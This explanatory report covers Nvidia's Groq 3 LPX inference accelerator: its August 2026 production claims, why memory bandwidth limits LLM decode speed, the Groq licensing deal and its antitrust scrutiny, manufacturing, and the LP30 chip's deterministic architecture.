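# Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX inference accelerator and its entry into full production in August 2026

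## What Nvidia announced, and how a language model produces text

Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 processor chips that Nvidia sells for the single job of generating a large language model's output very quickly for each person or program using the model. Nvidia licensed the underlying technology from the start-up Groq, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026). On 24 August 2026, at the Hot Chips conference on processor design, Nvidia announced that the rack was in full production. The first cloud company to adopt it is Nebius, which "plans to bring" it to Token Factory, its service for running AI models.

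The main evidence in the press release is a speed test in which Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models and services, recorded 3,400 output tokens per second from the rack. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one. The test used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Each request contained 100,000 input tokens. Nvidia calls this the fastest result on record for that model, and also claims "4x faster responsiveness" than the nearest alternative platform. Responsiveness seems to mean output speed for one user, because Groq, which runs its own cloud service and plans to be an early customer, repeats the figure as "4x higher interactivity". The comparison is not quite like for like, because Nvidia's number came from a private pre-release system and the rivals' numbers came from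 public services in live use, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX enters full production* points out. Nvidia also promises coding tasks "in minutes versus hours" but gives no measurement for that in the press release.

The LPX rack works alongside graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose parallel processors on which companies train and run most AI models, and does not replace them. Nvidia pairs it with Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that the company still describes as the flexible, general-purpose system of the two. According to Nvidia's launch blog, the GPUs process the input and the LPX rack speeds up the generation of the output. GPUs remain more efficient when only total output matters and users can tolerate delays, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on the conference talk. Fast answers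 for one user and high total output for many users call for different hardware because of how a language model generates text.

### From the input to the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. At each step, the model takes into account all the tokens in its context, which consists of the user's request, any documents or code that came with it, and the output so far. An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task with tools such as a code compiler, and the output of each turn is added to the context of the next. Nvidia describes agent sessions that grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

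The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, combines information from the tokens in the context. For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

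Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. The feed-forward network (FFN) comes after attention, processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the small open models measured in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026), the FFN accounts for about 407 of the 470 megabytes in each layer.

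A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. They therefore never change once the model has computed them, as Lockwood explains in a set of notes on inference, and the software can keep them in memory instead of working them out afresh for every new token. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × tokens in the context × bytes per number

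The 2 covers one key and one value, and the heads are parallel attention calculations within a layer. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits per number, the product is 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2, or 57,344 bytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 5.7 GB, compared with about 15 GB for the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens. GPT-3, whose older design gives every head its own keys and values, would need 618 GB for the same length, more than the 350 GB its weights take.

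Every request begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole input, many tokens at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first output token. An article in ACM Queue explains that the duration of prefill determines the time to first token, the wait before any output appears. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. The system cannot simply run the decode steps of one answer in parallel, because step 501 needs the token from step 500 as its input.

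Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each layer has many parallel FFNs, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model from June 2026, has about 550 billion and uses about 55 billion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). All the experts must still be in memory, because the routing network may select any of them for the next token. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

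### Why memory limits the speed for one user

A GPU keeps the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because the processor's own memory is far too small to hold a large model. At every decode step, the GPU must therefore move all the weights that step uses from HBM to the arithmetic units. With a single user, it uses each weight it moves for only one multiplication and one addition. In prefill, it can move a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens.

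According to Nvidia's specifications, the Rubin GPU can perform 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second but read only 19.2 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second from its HBM, so it has time for about 910 operations on each byte it reads. Decode for one user needs only two operations per byte, which would keep the arithmetic units at roughly 0.2% of capacity. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of decode across very different chips, puts the figure at 1% or less when a system serves few users at a time.

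Reading the weights therefore sets the pace, and the pace has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Generating each token with a dense 31-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, requires reading 31 GB from memory. Nvidia's target bandwidth for Rubin was 22 TB/s, and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* still gave that figure in July 2026. At that rate, reading 31 GB takes about 1.4 milliseconds, which limits output to about 710 tokens per second. Nvidia's current table lists 19.2 TB/s, which lowers the limit to about 620. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s and that first shipments would probably be closer to 20.

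More arithmetic power would not raise either number. Artificial Analysis recorded 3,400 tokens per second, about five times what one Rubin GPU could reach on a model of this size if it had to read every weight again for each token.

The formula describes an ideal case. It leaves out the KV cache, which the GPU must also read at each step, so a fuller version divides the bandwidth by the combined size of the weights and cache. With a 10 GB cache, the ceiling drops from 620 to about 470. Real systems also use only part of their bandwidth. Chen timed decode for a single user on four Nvidia GPUs and found that the slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth with Qwen-2.5-7B, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Chen attributes this to the time the host processor spends launching the many small programs in each step, which stays the same however fast the memory is. When Chen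 recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it, the H100 sped up by a factor of 1.26, while the L4 barely sped up. That speedup would raise the H100 from 27% to only about 34% of its peak bandwidth, so most of the gap must have some other cause. Production software often uses the replay technique already and should do better than Chen's baseline.

To generate tokens faster than one GPU allows, an operator can reduce the bytes read per token or increase the memory bandwidth. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the bytes. With an MoE, the chip reads only the experts that the token needs. At 8 bits, Nemotron 3 Ultra would require reading about 55 GB per token instead of 550 GB, although the full 550 GB would not fit in the 288 GB of one Rubin GPU. Spreading the weights over several chips adds their bandwidths, but the chips must then exchange partial results many times per token,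 and Nvidia acknowledges that with few users the exchange can take longer than the time it saves. Groq keeps the weights in SRAM, memory built into the processor chip. SRAM holds little data, but Nvidia gives its bandwidth as 150 TB/s per chip, nearly eight times that of a Rubin GPU's HBM.

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token from each reading of the weights. A quick method, often a much smaller draft model, first generates the next few tokens. The main model then processes the whole draft in one pass, much as in prefill, calculating which token it would have produced at each position. The software keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, puts the main model's own token there and discards the rest. If the draft has four tokens and the first three match, the pass yields four tokens (three from the draft and one correction). If the first token is wrong, the pass still yields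 one. In this simplest form, the text is the same as the main model would have produced alone, and a poor draft only slows generation. An average of three tokens per pass would raise the ceiling set by memory bandwidth from 620 tokens per second to about 1,860, before accounting for the time spent drafting.

### Interactivity against throughput

The two common measures of a serving system's speed are interactivity, the number of output tokens per second for one user, and throughput, the number of output tokens per second for all users combined. Vendors often give throughput per megawatt of power. Higher interactivity benefits a user waiting for an answer or an agent making dozens of model calls in a row. The operator's cost per token depends mostly on throughput.

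Batching raises throughput by handling many requests together. At each step, the system reads the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch, producing one token per user. The arithmetic units are mostly idle with one user, so they have ample spare capacity for the extra work. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), memory bandwidth allows a single user about 145 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on an older A100 GPU, while the arithmetic units could support on the order of 10,000.

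Each request also brings its own KV cache, however, and reading one user's cache does nothing for the others. The step grows longer with every user:

time per step ≈ (weights + users × KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table below applies this to the same 31-billion-parameter model on one Rubin GPU at 19.2 TB/s. It assumes a 1 GB cache per user, roughly what 8,000 tokens of context take in Llama 3 8B, and leaves out speculative decoding and all overheads.

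| Users in the batch | Memory read per step | Time per step | Interactivity (tokens/s for one user) | Throughput (tokens/s in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 GB | 1.7 ms | 600 | 600 |
| 8 | 39 GB | 2.0 ms | 490 | 3,900 |
| 64 | 95 GB | 4.9 ms | 200 | 12,900 |
| 256 | 287 GB | 14.9 ms | 67 | 17,100 |

Going from one user to eight raises total output more than sixfold and slows each user by less than a fifth. Going from 64 to 256 adds only a third to the total and cuts each user's speed by two thirds, because by then almost nine tenths of the traffic is KV cache. The GPU's memory is also nearly full at that point, with 287 of its 288 GB in use. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on predicting the performance of serving systems, identifies memory capacity as the final limit on batch size. With long contexts, far fewer users are enough to reach that limit. At 100,000 tokens, a cache like that of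 Llama 3 8B takes about 13 GB per user, so one Rubin GPU could hold the 31 GB of weights and the caches of only 19 users.

Batching saves less at first for an MoE, because different tokens use different experts and a larger batch makes the system read more of the model. If each token used a random tenth of the experts, eight tokens together would need about 57% of them and 32 tokens about 97%. *Cacheable by Design* (2026), a study of MoE models on small machines, likewise notes that many simultaneous users together need close to the whole model. With a single user, an MoE has the advantage of reading only a small part of the model for each token. That advantage shrinks as the batch grows, until the batch is large enough to spread the work of reading the whole model across many tokens.

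Throughput figures calculated this way are also upper limits. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn calculates 12.75 milliseconds per token for 64 users, with 69.3 GB of weights, 16.1 GB of KV cache and 6.7 TB/s of bandwidth, but adds that real systems reach 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput.

An operator therefore has to trade speed for each user against cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates curves for well-known models that show the highest speed one user can get at each cost per token. Nvidia showed a version of this curve at Hot Chips, plotting tokens per second per watt against tokens per second per user. ServeTheHome reports that GPUs produce the most text per watt when they serve many users slowly, and that their efficiency falls quickly as the speed for each user rises. Nvidia is selling the LPX rack for the fast end of the curve, where its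 own charts still show total output per watt falling as the LPUs take over more of the work.

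## How Groq's chip came to Nvidia, and what "full production" means

Jonathan Ross, an engineer who had worked on Google's first AI chip, founded Groq in 2016. The company called its design a language processing unit (LPU) and sold access to it through a cloud service, GroqCloud. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced the agreement that gave Nvidia the technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented the third-generation chip, LP30, as part of the Vera Rubin product line at the company's GTC conference in March 2026. He has since stepped down, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Huang said at GTC that the chip would reach the market in the second half of the year, very likely in the third quarter. The August announcement fell within that period.

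Three months is too short to design a processor. Making a wafer on an advanced process takes about that long by itself, and Samsung was already producing the chip by March. The design must have been finished or nearly finished when Nvidia signed the agreement, so LP30 is essentially Groq's chip in Nvidia's rack.

### A licence, a group of new employees and $17 billion

The deal was legally a licence combined with hiring, though press accounts have variously called it a licence, an acquisition and a hiring deal. Groq announced a non-exclusive licence for its inference technology and said that Ross, company president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia. It also said that Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and that GroqCloud would keep running. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) matches this description and adds that Nvidia bought no customer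 contracts, existing products or shares in Groq.

Groq therefore remained a separate company and kept its customers and cloud business. It also kept the names "Groq" and "LPU", which Nvidia uses under licence, according to the small print of its August statement (Nvidia, 2026). The technology licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others, but it has far fewer people to develop it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* reports that Groq lost its founder and senior engineers and has been raising $650 million to rebuild around the remaining team.

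Press reports usually put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. The Next Web suggests that the higher figure may include the value of the hiring arrangement, but could not establish this. It would make sense, since companies normally treat retention shares for new employees as future pay and leave them out of the purchase price. The $17 billion figure is the better one for what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq itself. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) lists a payment of $2.94 billion to Groq for the six months to 26 July, which would leave about $1.1 billion to pay.

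In its accounts, Nvidia valued the developed technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the amount recorded, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

US accounting rules allow a buyer to record goodwill only when it has acquired a business rather than a collection of assets. Nvidia therefore accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business, yet a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald that Nvidia "did not acquire Groq". The two positions are compatible, because a team and its technology can count as a business under accounting rules even without the company that employed the team. Still, the accounts make it hard to regard the deal as an ordinary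 technology licence with some recruitment.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

Companies must report large mergers to US competition authorities, which can try to block them, but a licence and a round of hiring do not obviously trigger the same duty. In a January letter to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) listed the Groq deal among several in which a large technology company hired a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up. They urged both agencies to stop companies from avoiding merger review this way. The FTC's chair had announced on 16 January that the agency would investigate such deals. On 19 March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Huang asking for the terms of the Groq agreement, which they said appeared "structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

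By then the Justice Department had apparently opened its own investigation. It did so shortly after the December announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report citing two people familiar with the matter. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia responded that the Groq story was an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. The Next Web points out that this defends the outcome but leaves open whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review.

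Merger law makes the government's case difficult, The Next Web explains, because it mainly concerns who controls a company, and Groq did not come under Nvidia's control by granting it a non-exclusive licence. Investigators would have to show that the arrangement worked like a merger even though Groq still exists. The accounting treatment might help them a little, as might Nvidia's similar deal with the AI company Poolside, in which Nvidia paid $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 people. Neither settles the question, since accounting rules and competition law define a purchase differently.

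Some of Groq's former engineers have sued its board over the deal, alleging that it kept billions from other shareholders, as Downing (2026) reported on 8 October in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. The Justice Department's investigation, which concerns competition, is more likely than the lawsuit to affect how Nvidia makes such deals in future.

### Why a decode chip replaced Rubin CPX

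Nvidia originally planned a different chip to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a processor for prefill. Nvidia rated it at up to 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and gave it 128 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory used in graphics cards, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. This suited prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Companies could have reserved HBM for the GPUs that handle decode.

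The Vera Rubin line-up that Nvidia showed in March had the Groq chip as its seventh member and no Rubin CPX. Whether Nvidia has cancelled CPX or only postponed it is less clear. A rough calculation suggests why decode came first. Suppose one Rubin GPU runs a dense 31-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per weight, on an input of 100,000 tokens. Prefill takes about two operations per weight per token:

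2 × 31 billion × 100,000 = 6.2 quadrillion operations

At the GPU's peak of 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, this takes about 0.35 seconds. That figure leaves out the attention scores, which add noticeable work at this length, and no real system reaches its peak. Generating a 2,000-token answer then takes 3.2 seconds at 620 tokens per second, the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. An infinitely fast prefill chip would cut the total from about 3.6 seconds to 3.2. Generating the answer at 3,400 tokens per second, the speed in Nvidia's August test, would instead cut the total to about 0.9 seconds.

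With agents, decode takes an even larger share of the time. If the software keeps the KV cache from one turn to the next, prefill has to process only the new tokens, such as the output of a test run, instead of the whole history. But for a 100-token answer to a question about a long new document, decode would take only 0.16 seconds, less than half the time of prefill, and a chip like CPX would be the more useful addition.

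CPX would also mainly have done, at lower cost, what a Rubin GPU already does well. The Groq chip offered much faster access to the weights, which Nvidia could not get by adding arithmetic capacity to a GPU. This explanation is inferred from how the two phases work, and Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons, such as wanting to compete with rivals that already sold fast decode.

### Who makes the chips and the racks

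Samsung makes LP30 on its 4-nanometre process, according to *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026). A Korean news report, *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* (Kwon, 2026), adds that Samsung's contract-manufacturing division produces all of the LPUs. Press reports in March said Samsung was raising output from roughly 9,000 wafers to about 15,000 as it moved on from samples. These figures did not come from Samsung or Nvidia, and the period they cover is uncertain.

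Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, assembles the chips into racks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) cites reports that Foxconn is the only supplier of the computing trays, which hold the chips and slide into the rack, and the main supplier of the cabinet assembly. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia showed at Hot Chips how it had designed the trays and the rack for mass production and for reliability after assembly.

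Wccftech gives initial estimates of 6,000 LPX racks from Foxconn in 2026 and another 10,000 in 2027, compared with 12,000 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in 2026. That would be one LPX rack for every two NVL72 racks in 2026, a large share for a product whose first cloud customer Nvidia named only in late August. If Foxconn started volume deliveries only after the August announcement, it would need to deliver about 1,400 LPX racks a month to reach 6,000 by year-end.

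The rack and wafer estimates may be inconsistent, and neither is solid enough to base a forecast on. At 256 chips per rack, 6,000 racks need about 1.54 million working chips, so 15,000 wafers would each have to yield about 102 to supply them all. Even with no defects, a standard 300-millimetre wafer yields that many only if each chip is smaller than about 540 square millimetres, allowing for incomplete chips around the edge. If the chip is larger, either the wafer figure covers less than a year's output or the rack estimate is too high.

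The public record also doesn't make clear who orders the chips from Samsung. Most of the evidence suggests that Nvidia does, though at least one trade report says Nvidia buys them from Groq. Shaik describes Samsung as making the chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia's annual report describes a licence to the technology, with no purchase of existing products. Nvidia's accounts list the $2.94 billion payment to Groq under financing, along with debt and dividends. Payments for chips that Nvidia meant to resell would belong under operating costs, so this payment was almost certainly an instalment on the licence deal.

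A separate supply contract is still possible, and neither the annual report's note on Groq nor the August statement identifies who orders the wafers. Nvidia most likely now orders from Samsung directly. Groq may well have placed the earliest orders, since the wafers Samsung was processing in March could have been ordered before the December deal. That would explain the trade report even if Groq is no longer the supplier.

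Nvidia has announced two successors. On its GTC roadmap, LP35 follows in 2027 and adds support for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. LP40 belongs to the Feynman generation of GPUs, planned for 2028. Wccftech reports that LP40 racks should start shipping in 2027, a year earlier than on the roadmap, but it may have confused the two chips.

### What "full production" covers

A copy of Nvidia's LPX product page from 15 April 2026 already describes the Vera Rubin platform as having "seven new chips in full production", the seventh being the Groq chip. The August statement applies the same phrase to Groq 3 LPX, which is the rack. The most natural reading is that chip production had reached volume by spring and rack production followed in August, but Nvidia doesn't define "full production" in either place.

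A new rack passes through several stages before a developer can use it. The factory produces chips in volume, another factory assembles racks in volume, the manufacturer ships them to customers, and a cloud company installs them and opens a service. Nvidia's statements place its two racks at different points:

| Stage | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in volume production | Nvidia's product page, by mid-April | Nvidia's product page, by mid-April |
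| Racks in volume production | "Now in full production", 24 August | Platform "ramping into full production", August results |
| Delivery to customers | No date or quantity in the August statement | Racks running at partners, August results; "has shipped", November results |
| Service open to developers | Nebius "plans to bring" it to its platform | Depends on each cloud company |

The phrase "full production" evidently does not indicate how far a product has got with customers, as the NVL72 column shows. In its August results, Nvidia described the Vera Rubin platform as still "ramping into full production", although racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. In the same list of highlights, it used the stronger phrase "now in full production" for the LPX but named no customer site where a rack was running. Nvidia first announced that the NVL72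 "has shipped" in the headline of its November results, seven months after the product page had described all the chips as being in full production.

The August statement is good evidence that Nvidia considered the LPX rack's design final and had begun building it in quantity. It does not give the number of racks, the production rate or a shipping date. Its legal notice says that many of the products described "remain in various stages" and that Nvidia will offer them when and if they become available. This wording is standard for technology companies, but it means the announcement does not commit Nvidia to a delivery date.

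Artificial Analysis ran the speed test on the pre-release system on 21 August, three days before the announcement, according to StorageReview. The test shows that working hardware existed by then, but not that any customer had it. Kwon notes that neither the size of Nebius's purchase nor the delivery schedule was public.

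## Inside the LP30 chip

Data crosses the LP30 in fixed 320-byte vectors (lists of numbers) and passes through specialised units that each do one kind of work. Before a program starts, a compiler (software that translates a model into instructions for the hardware) sets what every unit will do in every clock cycle, the smallest step of the chip's timing. Engineers call this deterministic execution. The hardware cannot change the order or timing of the work, so the same program always takes the same number of cycles.

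Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed public description of the design in *Think Fast*, a paper on Groq's first chip, then called the Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP). Nvidia has published less about the LP30 but describes the same units and vector size. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) write in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report on the GTC announcements, that the two chips also have very similar layouts. The unit counts and delays below are for the TSP, and the LP30's may differ.

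### The units and the streams between them

A conventional multi-core processor repeats one complete core many times, each with its own arithmetic, memory access and control. Groq instead grouped parts of the same kind into columns called slices, which sit side by side across the chip. Instructions travel vertically within a slice, and data travels horizontally from slice to slice. Each slice of the TSP is 20 tiles high and each tile handles 16 bytes, so a vector is 320 bytes long and holds 320 numbers at 8 bits each. Larger number formats use several vectors side by side.

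Memory units store weights, inputs and intermediate results in SRAM. The TSP has 88 memory slices, 44 in each half of the chip. They also hold the program, which leaves less space for weights. Matrix units multiply vectors by weights, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. The TSP has four of them, each a grid of 320 by 320 cells with one 8-bit weight per cell. Vector units work on each number separately, for example to add two vectors or convert numbers to another format. The TSP has 16 small arithmetic units for each of the 320 positions in a vector, and the compiler can chain them so that results pass from one to the next without going through memory.

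Switch units rearrange the numbers within a vector. Every number crosses the chip in its own lane, so outside the matrix units the chip can combine the fifth number of one vector only with the fifth number of another. Before it can add the fifth number to the two-hundredth, a switch unit must move one of them into the other's lane. Switch units can also shift a whole vector up or down, or turn the rows of a block of numbers into columns.

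Vectors travel between the units on streams. A stream is a chain of registers (small storage cells between the slices). In every cycle, each register passes its value to the next. The TSP has 32 streams running east and 32 running west. A unit can use a value as it passes, replace it with a result or leave it alone. A value that no unit replaces moves on until it reaches the edge of the chip, where it is discarded.

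Abts and colleagues show the difference from an ordinary processor by adding two vectors, X and Y. An ordinary core loops through the vectors, each time loading a piece of X and a piece of Y into its registers, adding them and storing the sum. The TSP needs four instructions for all 320 numbers. One memory slice reads X onto a stream, another reads Y onto a second stream, a vector unit adds the two as they pass, and a memory slice writes the result.

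An instruction and its data must reach a tile in the same cycle. The instruction enters the slice at the bottom and moves up one tile per cycle, so it takes 20 cycles to reach the whole vector. Each 16-byte section of the vector therefore travels one cycle behind the section below it. In the LP30, according to StorageReview, instructions enter from both the top and the bottom and move towards the middle. That would halve the time needed to reach the whole vector if the slices are still 20 tiles high.

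### One multiplication from SRAM to result

Take an input vector of three numbers, (2, 1, 3), and a weight matrix with two columns, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 4, −3). The product has one number per column:

2×1 + 1×0 + 3×2 = 8

2×1 + 1×4 + 3×(−3) = −3

On the chip, zeros would fill the unused positions. The calculation then goes through these steps:

1. Before the run, the compiler chooses a place in SRAM for the weights and another for the input, preferably close to the units that will use them.
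2. Memory slices read the weights onto several streams at once. The matrix unit takes them off the streams and installs them in its grid, one weight per cell.
3. A memory slice reads the input onto a stream. In the grid, the 2 meets the weights 1 and 1, the 1 meets 0 and 4, and the 3 meets 2 and −3. Each cell multiplies its pair and adds the product to a running sum for its column.
4. The sums, 8 and −3, leave the grid as 32-bit numbers and travel to a vector unit. It converts them back to 8 bits and applies whatever function the model calls for next. If that function replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (8, 0).
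5. A memory slice writes the result to SRAM, or the stream carries it directly to the next unit.

A full grid does 102,400 multiplications in one pass, and the matrices in a language model are much larger. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) explains how the compiler divides the work. Each step multiplies up to 320 inputs by a block of weights with 320 columns, and at 8 bits the TSP can do four such steps per cycle. One matrix in an expert of DeepSeek R1, a large open MoE model, has 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns, so it needs 23 × 7 = 161 blocks. The blocks at the edges are partly empty, so about 89% of the cells are used.

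Installing the weights takes far longer than using them. The TSP takes just under 40 cycles to read 409,600 weights from SRAM and install them in its four grids, including travel time. With one user, the chip multiplies those weights by only one vector before it has to load the next set. Memory bandwidth therefore limits single-user decode on this chip as it does on a GPU, though at a much higher speed.

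### Finding arrival times by addition

Data moves exactly one hop per cycle, so the distance between two units in hops is also the travel time in cycles. Abts and colleagues give the time for an instruction to run and deliver its result as:

T = N + d + δ

N is the number of tiles in the slice, d is the delay of the operation, and δ is the distance to the unit that will use the result.

Suppose a memory slice starts reading X in cycle 100, a read takes 5 cycles and the vector unit is 8 hops away. The first section of X arrives in cycle 100 + 5 + 8 = 113, and the other 19 sections follow one per cycle. For the whole vector, T is 20 + 5 + 8 = 33 cycles. Y is in a memory slice on the other side of the vector unit, 11 hops away. To arrive in cycle 113 as well, its read must start in cycle 113 − 5 − 11 = 97. The compiler schedules the two reads for cycles 97 and 100 and times the addition for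 cycle 113. (These delays are invented for the example. The compiler has the real ones in the definition of each instruction.)

Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now a vice president at Nvidia, says that in ten cycles a piece of data will be exactly ten hops away, according to StorageReview. Moving data along a single line also makes scheduling easier for the compiler than if data moved freely in two dimensions.

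The TSP has 144 instruction queues, which the compiler has to keep synchronized. It does so mostly with an instruction that makes a queue wait for a set number of cycles, up to about 65,000. At the start of a program, one signal releases all the queues together, which takes 35 cycles. After that, the units on the chip can pass data to one another without further signals, because the compiler has already scheduled each instruction.

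For their 2022 paper, Abts and colleagues at Groq tested the compiler's timing predictions by running BERT-Large, an older language model, 24,240 times on four TSPs. The answer came back within 1,225 microseconds in 99% of the runs and within 1,300 in all of them. Most runs came within 2% of the time the compiler had calculated. They attribute the variation to the connection with the host computer, which moves the inputs and outputs and lies outside the compiler's schedule. A smaller version of the model, run on a single chip, matched the predictions about as closely. Groq made these measurements itself, on the first generation of the chip, but they are fairly direct evidence that the timing works as described.

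Fixed timing also fixes the order of additions. Computers round the results of floating-point sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a GPU the order may vary with how the software divides the work, so a language model can give slightly different outputs for the same input. The LPU adds in the order set by the compiler. According to StorageReview, the chip also adds up 320 products before rounding once. Groq says this gives roughly the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic from 16-bit inputs.

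### What Groq left out

Ordinary processors use caches, branch prediction and out-of-order execution to speed up programs whose behaviour is hard to predict. The LP30 has none of these, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports, and the TSP also did without hardware arbitration. The basic reason, according to XPU.pub, a site that covers AI processors, is that techniques like caching and out-of-order execution change the machine's state outside the compiler's control, which would ruin the schedule.

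A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the arithmetic units for quick access. If the data isn't there, the program waits for slower memory. Abts and colleagues accept that caches greatly improve performance but object that they put no limit on the worst case. Without a cache, every read from SRAM takes a known time, but the compiler must choose the exact location of every vector, and the hardware cannot automatically fetch data that did not fit. Groq's engineers saved about 5,500 cycles on ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, by rearranging the data so that one step could begin before the previous one had finished. This cut the running time by roughly a tenth.

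Branch prediction guesses which way a program will go at an "if", so that the processor can start work before it has the answer. Running a neural network mostly means performing the same sequence of multiplications whatever the input, and the LPU has no unit for branches. It therefore loses no time to wrong guesses, but it also can't skip work that turns out to be unnecessary. For instance, the TSP doesn't use sparsity, a family of techniques that save time by leaving out multiplications by zero, because the running time would then depend on the data.

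With out-of-order execution, a processor looks ahead in the program and runs whichever instructions already have their inputs. This hides unpredictable delays but needs a lot of control hardware. The TSP instead relies on the compiler to find all the work that can overlap, and instruction control takes up less than 3% of its area. If an input were late, the hardware could not fill the gap with other work.

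Arbitration decides which unit goes first when two need the same wire or memory bank, and the other has to wait. The LPU has no queues where data could wait, so the compiler must ensure that transfers never collide. A scheduling error probably does more harm than on a GPU, because stream registers keep no record of where a value came from or where it should go. A mistimed value would be overwritten or lost instead of arriving late.

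### The work this leaves to the compiler

To fix the schedule, the compiler needs the size of every matrix, the order of the operations and the location of all the data before the program runs. Groq developed its compiler before its first prototype hardware, according to WikiChip's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*.

Every new model must be compiled before it can run, and if the model is spread over several chips, the compiler produces a separate program for each chip. Changing the number of chips or the number format should also require a new schedule, since both change the amount of data each chip handles. Retraining a model without changing its structure should not require one, because the timing doesn't depend on the values of the weights. ServeTheHome reports from the conference talk that Nvidia has made the LPU a supported target of CUDA, its programming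 platform. That should make the chip easier to use for developers who already write for Nvidia's GPUs, but they will still need to compile their models.

Parts of language-model serving fit a fixed schedule poorly. The context grows with every token, users come and go, and an MoE's routing network chooses different experts each time. A compiler could plan for a maximum size and leave some of the work empty, or it could produce several versions of the program. For experts, the TSP has an instruction that reads from addresses supplied by the data. A program could use it to fetch whichever weights the routing network selected without changing its own instructions. Nvidia acknowledged at Hot Chips that it needs to schedule such changing workloads statically. Patel and colleagues argue that the FFN suits the LPU because it needs only the current token's data, whereas attention has to read a constantly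 changing KV cache and is better left to GPUs.

Speed also depends on the compiler. An early version of Groq's compiler split BERT-Large across four chips by balancing only the amount of arithmetic. Accounting for data movement as well raised throughput by about 26% on the same hardware, according to a 2022 paper by Groq's engineers. Operators can expect some models to run well below their potential at first and to get faster with later software.

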